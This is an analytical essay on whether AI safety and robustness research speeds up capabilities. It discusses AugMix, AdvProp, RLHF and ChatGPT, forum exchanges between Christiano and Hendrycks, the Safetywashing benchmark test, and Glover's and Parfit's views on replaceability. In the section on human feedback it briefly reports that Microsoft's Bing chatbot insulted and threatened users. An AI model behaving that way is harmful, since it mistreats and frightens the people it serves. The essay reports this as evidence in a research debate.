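Shapley values also depend on how you count the contributors. Suppose the mainstream line consists of two teams, either of which would have produced the technique worth 0.5. With three contributors, the robustness line comes first in only a third of the possible orders, so its value falls to (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.37, even though the robustness research hasn't changed and removing it would still lower the total by 0.2. This is a serious weakness in a field where people like Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph worked on both attacks and augmentation, because there is no natural way to separate the contributors.

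The size of the group to remove depends on who is making the decision. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post from 2023, argues that safety researchers shouldn't justify publishing work that advances capabilities by saying others would soon have done it, because their small accelerations add up if they all reason this way. That is correct when safety researchers are one another's replacements, as the two teams would be if both had worked on Parisi's conjecture for the same funder. A rule for all safety researchers should therefore be judged by removing all of them at once. For masking, the answer is still close to zero because, as far as anyone can tell from the papers, neither team was part of that group.

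### The effect on the whole field

It is hard to tell from a few tenths of a point on ImageNet how much faster AI as a whole advanced. One much-discussed estimate starts instead from the number of researchers. It comes from a forum discussion of the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, which appeared in January 2023. The writer was almost certainly Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop training with human feedback, since a reply refers to the writer's own early work on that method.

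The estimate is that if 10 percent of researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover into capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Adding 10 percent more people to capabilities research would speed progress up by only perhaps 3 percent, because researchers get in one another's way and much of the progress comes from computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so their effect should be smaller. It would be below 1 percent only if they were less than a third as effective at advancing capabilities as people who do it on purpose. A 1 percent speed-up would save about five weeks over ten years.

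The writer called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn. The 3 percent is a judgment not based on data, and the argument is about averages. If a few ideas account for most progress, a small group with one of them could have an effect far out of proportion to its size.

One reply made that objection directly, arguing that some of the most valuable ideas seemed to come from people concerned with safety, who are more inclined to imagine advanced AI and to look for designs more interesting than adding layers to a network. Its main example was human feedback, and it suggested that research on the inner workings of networks might inspire new architectures next.

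The reply was that safety researchers have many interesting ideas, but most of them have no bearing on progress. In this view, the field has persistently overrated clever ideas and underrated spending money on larger networks. To the extent that people who care about safety sped up AI, they did so mostly by correcting that mistake early, especially when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3. They expected GPT-3 to be a big advance in capabilities, so it was not an accidental result of safety research.

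The robustness techniques fit the low estimate better than they fit the reply. AugMix is the only one with a clear link to safety-motivated researchers, and its gain over AutoAugment in accuracy on clean images was small. But these are a handful of techniques, mostly for image classifiers, and the reply's best example is a method for language models.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. People compare or score a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains to get high predicted scores. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step toward harder safety problems. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the method, and some people in AI safety concluded that safety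 research had set off a commercial race.

Christiano replied that the acceleration was small. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes his main argument. Training a model to imitate good answers, he argued, works nearly as well as human feedback, and cruder methods can fix many of the obvious problems. He also argued that as human feedback became more important commercially, somebody became more certain to develop it. He guessed, "wildly" by his own description, that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

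His argument about growing importance changes the delay formula, because the rediscovery rate r is no longer constant. Suppose a technique has no commercial value for three years and is then worth 0.7 points for two. If r stays at 0.05 per year throughout, the first discoverers would be expected to account for 82 percent of the 1.4 point-years of use. If r jumps to 1 per year as soon as the technique becomes valuable, their share falls to 37 percent, even though they found it three years before anyone needed it.

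A critic in the comments argued that if the idea had been bound to come, someone else should have used it before ChatGPT. By the critic's reckoning, a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and no other capabilities laboratory had built its own system for human feedback except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The gap was actually longer. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dates GPT-3 to almost three years before January 2023, well over two years before ChatGPT.

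A longer gap strengthens the critic's point, but not decisively. Even with r = 0.5, there is about a 30 percent chance that nobody appears in 2.4 years. The other laboratories also didn't need to rediscover human feedback, because OpenAI had published papers on it. Their inaction shows a lack of interest. They may have missed a valuable opportunity, or the method may not yet have been worth much to them.

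Altman's account contains evidence for both sides. He says that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI kept urging them to build a chat product. Nobody quite did, so OpenAI built one itself. This supports Christiano's view that the free and convenient chat interface caused much of the excitement, since the model had attracted far less attention without it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that AI research was not an efficient market before ChatGPT, and that something obvious to one group may not be obvious to others. Altman's account supports this too, because outside developers had about ten months to build a product with enormous demand and didn't quite do it.

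The two sides also disagreed about how well a substitute for human feedback would have worked. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He cited comparisons of two OpenAI models, one tuned on highly rated answers and the other trained with human feedback. The difference between them was real but modest. The critic considered human feedback more flexible and better at preventing embarrassing answers. In early 2023 the critic added the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. Someone outside Microsoft had guessed that it was trained without human feedback. Another participant thought that Microsoft had just trained it badly. If so, the chatbot is weak evidence of how good the best substitute would have been.

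The disagreement between Christiano and the critic shrank when they put numbers on it. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a total of $200 to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 percent under that definition of AI investment. He estimated that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, or at least four to eight weeks, and Christiano attributed much less to it. None of these figures was measured, but even the critic's estimates were of weeks or months, not years.

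A different commenter argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work did nothing for safety either, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most research has its effect in this way. Because the same delay applies to a technique's benefits and its harms, the factor (1 − e^(−rT))/r in the formula multiplies both, so a high rediscovery rate shrinks both without changing which is larger.

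However, a substitute can change the balance by replacing a method's capability gain but not its safety gain. On CIFAR-10, for example, AutoAugment would have supplied all of AugMix's gain on clean images but only 3 of the 16.5 points AugMix gained on corrupted ones.

### Do early gains compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that a small increase in capability today produces a much larger difference years later, because progress looks exponential until a line of research runs out. The post illustrates this with a graph in which a small increase brings a lethal AI system much closer.

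Commenters pointed out that an exponential curve doesn't behave like this when the question is how much sooner a milestone arrives. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5 percent. Every later milestone then arrives log₂(1.05) = 0.07 years sooner, or about 26 days, whether it is one year away or thirty. The absolute gap in capability grows, but the time gained stays fixed at the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. One commenter also noticed that the "small" increase on the graph was as large as all the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the remaining time. The reply was that the graph was only meant to illustrate compounding.

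Early gains can matter more if progress is faster than exponential. One commenter suggested it might be hyperbolic. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square of capability, capability approaches infinity at a definite date, and a 5 percent rise in capability shortens the remaining time by about 4.8 percent. That brings the date forward by about eleven months if it is twenty years away, but only three months if it is five years away. Nobody in the discussion showed that AI progress follows such a curve.

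Christiano argued that slower progress later would partly offset faster progress now. If AI looks a year more advanced today, he suggested, later milestones might arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips, training people and raising investment still take time. Safety researchers would lose a year now but gain half a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI, and the two would cancel if time then is worth twice as much to them. He still thought that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance by 2023. Both ratios are guesses, and the argument applies only where these other processes limit AI progress.

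### How large a share could one technique have?

One way to test a claim about acceleration is to check whether all such claims could be true together. Christiano complained that if the critic's way of assigning billions of dollars to ChatGPT were applied to every comparable event, it would explain far more than the total change in AI investment. He later conceded part of the point, because the squares of independent effects add up, so each effect can be larger than an equal division suggests. If a hundred independent events each shift investment by $10 billion up or down, the typical total shift is √(100 × 10²) = $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

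Improvements in training efficiency multiply, so their shares are easiest to compute with logarithms. Suppose that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result a thousandfold over some period, and that one technique reduces it by a factor of 1.1. The technique's share of the algorithmic progress is ln 1.1/ln 1,000, or about 1.4 percent. Christiano guessed that capabilities research accounts for less than 30 percent of everything that brings advanced AI closer, with the rest coming from sources such as more computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce. If so, the technique accounts for at most about 0.4 percent of the total, before allowing for substitutes or rediscovery.

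Actual progress has been much more uneven than a series of small improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to attribute the efficiency gains in language models to individual innovations. Most of the innovations they tested contributed little, and a large part of the total came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, a regularizer or an augmentation could account for only part of a fairly small remainder.

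The transformer's advantage also grew with computation, so its share of the credit depends on the scale you measure at. AdvProp presents a smaller version of the same problem. When Xie's team added it to AutoAugment, accuracy fell by 0.2 points on the smallest EfficientNet and rose by 0.7 on the large one, so how much credit robustness research deserves for it depends on which network people would have used.

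## Should the researcher's motive or the technique's effect decide what counts as spillover?

The word "spillover" implies that the research was supposed to produce something else. Higher accuracy is spillover if the team was after something different, such as robustness, but not if the team set out to raise accuracy. Motive therefore helps to settle where a gain came from. Finding out whether there was a gain, and how large it was, requires measuring the effect, because a team that wants robustness may end up with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or no change.

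The spillover label matters because people act on it. A funder that wants to make AI safer without speeding up its development has to decide which projects to avoid, and a researcher with an unpublished technique has to decide whether to release it. Neither can use a definition that depends on facts nobody will know for years.

### Measuring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to judge safety work by its effects. They recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and how much it changes a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet. If two methods raise the safety metric by the same amount but only one also raises general capabilities, they consider the other a clearer improvement, because a more capable model can be either safer or more dangerous.

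Their standard of comparison is what would have happened by default. ImageNet classifiers with higher accuracy also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. A method that raises both scores along the usual trend has made the model no safer than any equally accurate model would be. The idea can be written as

differential gain = S − s(C),

where S is the safety score with the new method, C is the model's capability, and s(C) is the safety score that ordinary models with capability C usually reach. Suppose ordinary models gain 2 points on the safety metric for each extra point of accuracy. A method that adds 1 point of accuracy and 2 points of safety has a differential gain of zero. If it adds 1 point of accuracy and 5 points of safety, the differential gain is 3.

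Sam Altman rejected this kind of separation in the interview that started the forum discussion about the under-1-percent estimate. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he thought capabilities and alignment (making AI do what people intend) were "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other. Christiano, who almost certainly wrote the main reply, answered that what matters is how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability. He argued that reaching that level sooner does not make them any safer at that level, and that weaker systems were not going to kill anyone in the meantime. He accepted that smarter systems would make fewer accidental errors, such as misreading a military crisis, but thought such errors were a small part of the danger.

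The result of such a comparison depends on the metric. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated confidence is, averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, which is worse. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, so the first scores better only because it is more accurate. Hendrycks advises safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, since it can improve just because the model has become more capable.

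Safety metrics can also conflict. Mixup reduced errors on corrupted images in the AugMix team's tests, but Hendrycks reports that it harms both anomaly detection and calibration. Mixup would therefore appear to improve both capability and safety if corruption robustness were the only safety measure, but to improve capability and harm safety if the only measure were anomaly detection.

The baseline matters just as much. The *Generalist++* method made an adversarially trained network more accurate on clean images, but still much less accurate than an ordinary one. This is a gain in general capabilities compared with earlier robust networks, but not compared with the best accuracy available to the field. It seems wrong to call this spillover, because the improvement only reduces the accuracy lost to a safety feature. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves count reducing the drawbacks of safety features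 as a benefit, since developers are then more likely to use them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika are also skeptical of good intentions, though in a narrower context than the labeling of papers. They imagine a laboratory arguing that it should race to build powerful AI before its competitors because its motives are the purest. They doubt that the lead would last, and think the resources might do more good in safety research. Their argument is about strategy, so it doesn't settle whether motive can help classify completed research.

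### What correlations between models leave out

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the idea of comparing safety with capability into a test for benchmarks. Hendrycks was the paper's last author. By "safetywashing" they mean passing off research as safety research when it does not improve safety more than it improves anything else. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
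2. Find the single weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The third step uses Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80 percent.

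Ren's team applied this to 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and one component accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. MT-Bench, which uses language models to grade conversations for qualities that people like, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so on these figures the two tests of alignment with human preferences are hard to distinguish from tests of general capability. A company could do well on both just by training a larger model.

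This is useful evidence about benchmarks, but it doesn't show what any one technique caused. Models differ in size, data and training method, and a correlation across models combines the effects of all three. A technique could improve safety without affecting capability even if the safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability across models. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between models, so a safety benchmark could correlate perfectly with capability even if the best model is hardly safer than the worst.

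For images, Ren's team used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score and correlated it with robustness to attack across 63 adversarially trained models. The correlation can't show whether adversarial training itself raised or lowered accuracy, because the comparison included no networks trained without it.

The AugMix paper compares ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with six alternatives. Three of the alternatives, including AugMix, improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, even though the rank correlation between the two accuracies across all seven methods is about −0.32. A negative correlation therefore doesn't show that researchers have to trade one for the other. To find out whether a technique caused a spillover, a researcher has to train the same network with and without it, as in these experiments.

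Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. They also report that it is hard to predict which safety benchmarks will be separate from capability, and that there are plausible verbal arguments on both sides. They see this difficulty as a reason to measure, but it also makes it harder to hold researchers responsible for effects they should have foreseen.

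### Should safety researchers avoid every gain?

In the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Christiano and another commenter argue at length about how much weight capability gains deserve. The other commenter is almost certainly Hendrycks, since they quote, as their own earlier writing, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote.

Hendrycks argued that safety researchers should aim for as little capability gain as possible. He agreed that the underlying goal was a better balance between safety and capabilities, which could in principle justify some gains. But he thought researchers would apply that goal badly because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, face strong incentives to make models more capable, and are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is also safe. A simple target might work better, just as a speed limit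 can prevent more accidents than letting drivers choose a speed they judge safe.

He also thought that what counts as safety research should change with the evidence. Improvements in adversarial robustness had reduced ImageNet accuracy. But if robustness research became the best way to raise it, he argued, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

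This argument combines two reasons for leaving a crowded field, but crowding strengthens one and weakens the other. If hundreds of capabilities researchers moved into adversarial robustness, one more safety researcher would accomplish less there, which is a good reason to leave. But someone else would also be more likely to produce any capability gain that the safety researcher would have made, so the concern about speeding up AI would be weaker. The newcomers would also pursue only the kind of robustness that raised accuracy. On small networks, AdvProp gained most from attacks too mild to interest a defender, and nobody trying to raise ImageNet accuracy has a reason to study strong attacks. Safety researchers might therefore do better to stay in the field and work on the part that mainstream researchers ignore.

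Christiano objected to the strict target itself. If one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability gain, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability gain for similar labor, he would prefer the second. He proposed judging research by

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI,

where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The second project is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, so whenever X is less than 9. A ratio of safety to capability would always favor the first project, however little it achieved, because its denominator is zero. Christiano said he had not seen a reasonable rough calculation from the safety community that supported its emphasis on capability gains.

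He was more sympathetic to a narrower restriction, that safety researchers shouldn't deliberately build larger models to study safety problems sooner. The capability gain is larger in that case because it is the purpose of the work, and most of the safety research can wait until other people have built such models. But waiting doesn't help researchers avoid every side effect. If research on a safety problem always makes AI somewhat more useful, researchers who follow the strict target will never do it.

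The two also used the word "capabilities" differently. Christiano pointed out that unreliable models are a major obstacle to many products, so any robustness research that works in practice will make AI more valuable, as will preventing models from confidently stating falsehoods. He complained that people were using "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he found too vague. Hendrycks replied that he did not equate general capabilities with commercial value, and that he treated ImageNet accuracy as the main measure of general capabilities in vision. He granted that safer systems are easier to sell and could therefore speed up AI, but considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. He added that the same concern, taken to an extreme, would rule out even discussing the danger of AI, since discussion also attracts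 investment.

Anyone can measure spillover as Hendrycks defines it, but the definition excludes a commercial effect that may matter more. A defense that lowers ImageNet accuracy by a point but makes a self-driving car reliable enough to sell would have no capabilities externality by this definition, although it could bring a lot of money into AI. Excluding this effect matters little for the techniques in question here, because their main reported benefit is accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

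### The case for judging by motive

The best argument for judging by motive is that researchers know their aims before they know their results. A funder must choose between proposals before anyone has run the experiments, and a stated aim is some of the best available evidence of what a team will do. The aim also affects what the team keeps. AugMix, for instance, discarded operations because they overlapped with its corruption test.

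Researchers' aims continue to matter after the first result. Those who built defenses kept making their attacks stronger, and clean accuracy fell, while Xie's team adapted much the same method to raise clean accuracy. This is some evidence that people who are not trying to raise capabilities will usually raise them less than people who are.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued that once researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, have decided not to work specifically toward more capable AI, any effect on capabilities probably doesn't matter from the standpoint of someone deciding in advance. Another participant disagreed, partly because many people who publish such research have made no such decision. Anthropic, then the biggest publisher in the field, also builds commercial models. The participant also did not accept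 that publication is harmless just because researchers aren't aiming to improve capabilities. That objection applies even to researchers who have made the commitment, because other people can use a published technique for whatever they like.

Judging by motive also gives odd results when different people do the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked on adversarial training for language models. A forum commenter called Dan H, whose account links to Hendrycks's website, pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already been working on similar projects, collecting examples that fool text models. The commenter asked: if Redwood's project was exciting alignment research, were Meta's researchers also doing alignment research, even though they were not worried about existential risk?

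Someone who judges by motive must count the same gain in accuracy as spillover when it comes from Redwood and as ordinary progress when it comes from Meta. That distinction is defensible for measuring how much the safety community has sped up AI, but absurd for judging how dangerous the technique is. The example is realistic, because Hendrycks judged that robustness research seldom improves general capabilities and made one exception, for hand-written adversarial text.

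Motives are also hard to establish. Mixup had two stated aims, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* played down the risk that most concerned its authors, and FreeLB had military funding for a purpose its authors had set aside. A team, its employer and its funder may want different things, so someone has to decide whose motive counts. Researchers also choose how to describe their aims. If funders rewarded safety motives or penalized capability motives, researchers would soon change the introductions to their papers, probably faster than they changed the research.

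Classifications of safety research often avoid motive altogether. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort it into four areas according to which part of a risk each area reduces:

| Area | What it does | Part of the risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Detects misuse, hidden functions and other dangers | Exposure |
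| Alignment | Makes the models themselves less dangerous | The hazard itself |
| Systemic safety | Reduces dangers in the wider setting where people use AI | All three |

By this scheme, a defense against adversarial examples is safety research whether its author is worried about human extinction, trying to stop spam or trying to satisfy reviewers. Funding doesn't reveal the motive either. Hendrycks says that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had put tens of millions of dollars into transparency research, which many safety researchers also value. Sorting by topic is convenient for a survey, but it would make all research on adversarial robustness a potential source of "safety spillover", including the large majority that people would have done for other reasons.

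### Effects that people could have foreseen

A third possibility is to hold researchers responsible only for capability gains that a well-informed person could have foreseen when they chose the project or published the result. Good intentions would not excuse a predictable gain, and bad luck would not make someone responsible for an unpredictable one. The size of the foreseeable effect is

expected gain = p × measured gain × useful life × counterfactual share,

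where p is the probability, judged at the time, that the research leads to a technique people adopt for its accuracy. Take the invented technique that adds 0.7 points for five years, of which 37 percent is counterfactual. Someone who already knew that it would succeed would expect 1.3 point-years. If researchers starting a project had good reason to think that such a result had only a 10 percent chance, the expected gain was 0.13 point-years. Judging them by the outcome would make their decision look ten times as harmful as it was.

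What people can foresee changes over time. In 2013 and 2014, a reader of the first two papers on adversarial examples would have expected training on them to improve accuracy, because both papers reported lower error on handwritten digits. By 2018, after a series of defenses that raised test error, the same reader would have expected such training to lower accuracy. The researchers who refined attacks and defenses in those years had little reason to expect that AdvProp would use their methods to improve accuracy in 2019.

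Ren's finding that correlations with capability are hard to predict suggests that researchers often can't foresee effects on capability when they choose a project. Foreseeing them is much easier by publication, because testing a new augmentation on clean images takes little extra work and most teams do it anyway. Teams that run the test know about any gain, and skipping it would be a poor excuse for not knowing. So for gains that a technique produces directly, judging by the effects foreseeable at publication is close to judging by measured effects.

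The harder cases are gains that other people make later by building on the research. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* discusses this worry in general, and *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes an example. The language model design H3 and its successor, Hyena, both drew on studies of how transformers work internally. The Hyena paper acknowledges that the work "would not have been possible" without such research. The case study concludes that these two designs probably would not bring advanced AI much closer, since they seemed unlikely to become the state of the art, but it treats the risk of publishing interpretability research as more serious because of them.

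In the forum exchange, Hendrycks said that he could not name a state-of-the-art model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability. H3 and Hyena don't contradict him, because they did not have to be state of the art to show that interpretability findings can lead to better models. But after H3, researchers could no longer reasonably say that nobody had built a better model from such findings, and would have to estimate how often this happens and how much it matters.

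An acknowledgment is also weak evidence of the size of the effect, because authors are generous in acknowledgments and "would not have been possible" is a conventional phrase. The Hyena team might have reached the same design another way, just as Between-Class learning reached nearly the same results as mixup.

### Four techniques under the three rules

Under the motive rule, a capability gain is spillover if the people who produced it were pursuing safety or robustness and the gain was not their goal. Under the effect rule, it is spillover if the field would have had less of it, or had it later, without robustness research, whatever anyone intended. Without that comparison, every improvement in accuracy by anybody would be spillover. The foreseeable-effect rule adds to the effect rule the condition that the gain was predictable to the robustness researchers whose work contributed to it.

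| Technique | Motive rule | Effect rule | Foreseeable-effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Yes. The aim was robustness to corruption. | Yes, but only slightly. AutoAugment supplied most of the clean accuracy. | Yes. Its operations came from a method already known to raise clean accuracy. |
| AdvProp | No. The aim was clean accuracy. | Yes, for large image classifiers. | Mostly no. Evidence from defenses pointed to lower accuracy. |
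| Virtual adversarial training | No. The aim was better generalization. | Yes, if discovering adversarial examples counts as robustness research. Otherwise, probably little. | Yes, on the same condition. The first papers already reported lower test error. |
| SAM | No. The aim was better generalization. | Little, and mainly through earlier timing. | No. Few people studying attacks on images could have expected it. |

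AugMix is the only one of the four that counts as spillover under all three rules, and its counterfactual gain in clean accuracy was small. Hendrycks, one of the leading promoters of the effect rule, was one of AugMix's two lead authors. AugMix does reasonably well by his later standard because it improved robustness far more than accuracy. It does less well under the strict version, which requires safety researchers to avoid capability gains, although it would be harsh to condemn a team for a few tenths of a percentage point.

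Whether AdvProp's higher accuracy counts as spillover depends on which research is being judged. It could count as spillover from earlier research on attacks and defenses, but not from the AdvProp paper, whose authors were trying to improve accuracy. AdvProp also produced spillover in the opposite direction, since a technique intended to improve clean accuracy made large classifiers more robust to corruption. Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar examples on a larger scale. Pretraining and self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data without human labels, make models more accurate and also improve several measures of robustness and monitoring.

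How much credit robustness research deserves for virtual adversarial training depends on whether the discovery of adversarial examples counts as robustness research, and none of the rules can answer that. Szegedy's team made the discovery out of curiosity about what networks learn. Robustness research gets a large share of the credit if we classify the discovery by its subject, but almost none if we classify it by its aim. For language, Hendrycks says that virtual adversarial attacks on text don't markedly improve general capabilities, although SMART's similar penalty did raise scores when used on its own.

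The worry that safety research speeds up AI requires a version of both the motive rule and the effect rule. Safety-motivated people must have done the research, and the field must have gained something from it that it would otherwise have lacked. A gain that meets only one condition, such as AdvProp's, matters to the history of robustness research but not to the choices of people who work on AI safety. The foreseeable-effect rule is the most useful for those choices because it relies only on information people have when they decide.

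### "Someone else would have done it"

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that nobody is to blame for introducing a technique the field would soon have had anyway, and maintains that merely plausible reasons are not enough to justify advancing AI capabilities. Moral philosophers have studied the same excuse in other settings.

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguishes the claim that someone else will do the harm anyway from the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. To answer the second claim, he imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he made no difference to anyone, yet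 the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a small share of a harm still counts. In the same way, a hundred projects that each brought dangerous AI one day closer would together bring it more than three months closer, even though no one could detect the effect of any single project.

Glover takes the claim about replacement more seriously. If someone else would do exactly the same thing, refusing doesn't prevent the harm, so a person who judges acts by their results has to consider side effects, such as whether refusing encourages others to refuse. He contrasts this with a principle he finds in the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should not let a lie enter the world through him, even if it will enter anyway. A researcher who accepts that principle has a reason not to publish a dangerous technique, however many rivals are about to publish it. A researcher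 who cares only about results would decide based on the number of rivals and how long withholding the technique would delay its release.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit defends a position between these two. He describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, because together they killed him. In Parfit's view, an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

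Suppose masking augmentations did harm by making AI more capable. Cutout and Random Erasing appeared within a day or two of each other, so each team could have said that the other would have published the technique anyway. By Parfit's reasoning, that would not excuse either team, because together they gave the field masking. Shapley values also assign each team a share, although Parfit was asking whether an act is wrong and Shapley was asking how to divide a total.

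The comparison has limits. Both gunmen know they are causing a death, but most machine learning researchers think a more accurate classifier is a good thing, and many of its uses are good. The mainstream teams in the group would not have agreed to stop, so a safety researcher who held back would have given up the benefits of the work without preventing any of the harm. Parfit's argument shows only that replaceability is not a complete defense. Someone still has to show that the set of acts was harmful and that its members had reason to know it.

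Parfit also applies the idea of replacement to good deeds. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, but someone else is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Joining the rescue would give you a share in saving a hundred lives, but you should save the ten, because then all hundred and ten survive.

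The same reasoning creates a problem for a safety researcher who argues that someone else would soon have produced the same gains. If so, the technique did less good as well as less harm, and the researcher's time would have been better spent on something nobody else was about to do. AugMix is easier to defend, because AutoAugment could have replaced most of its clean accuracy but little of its robustness to corruption.
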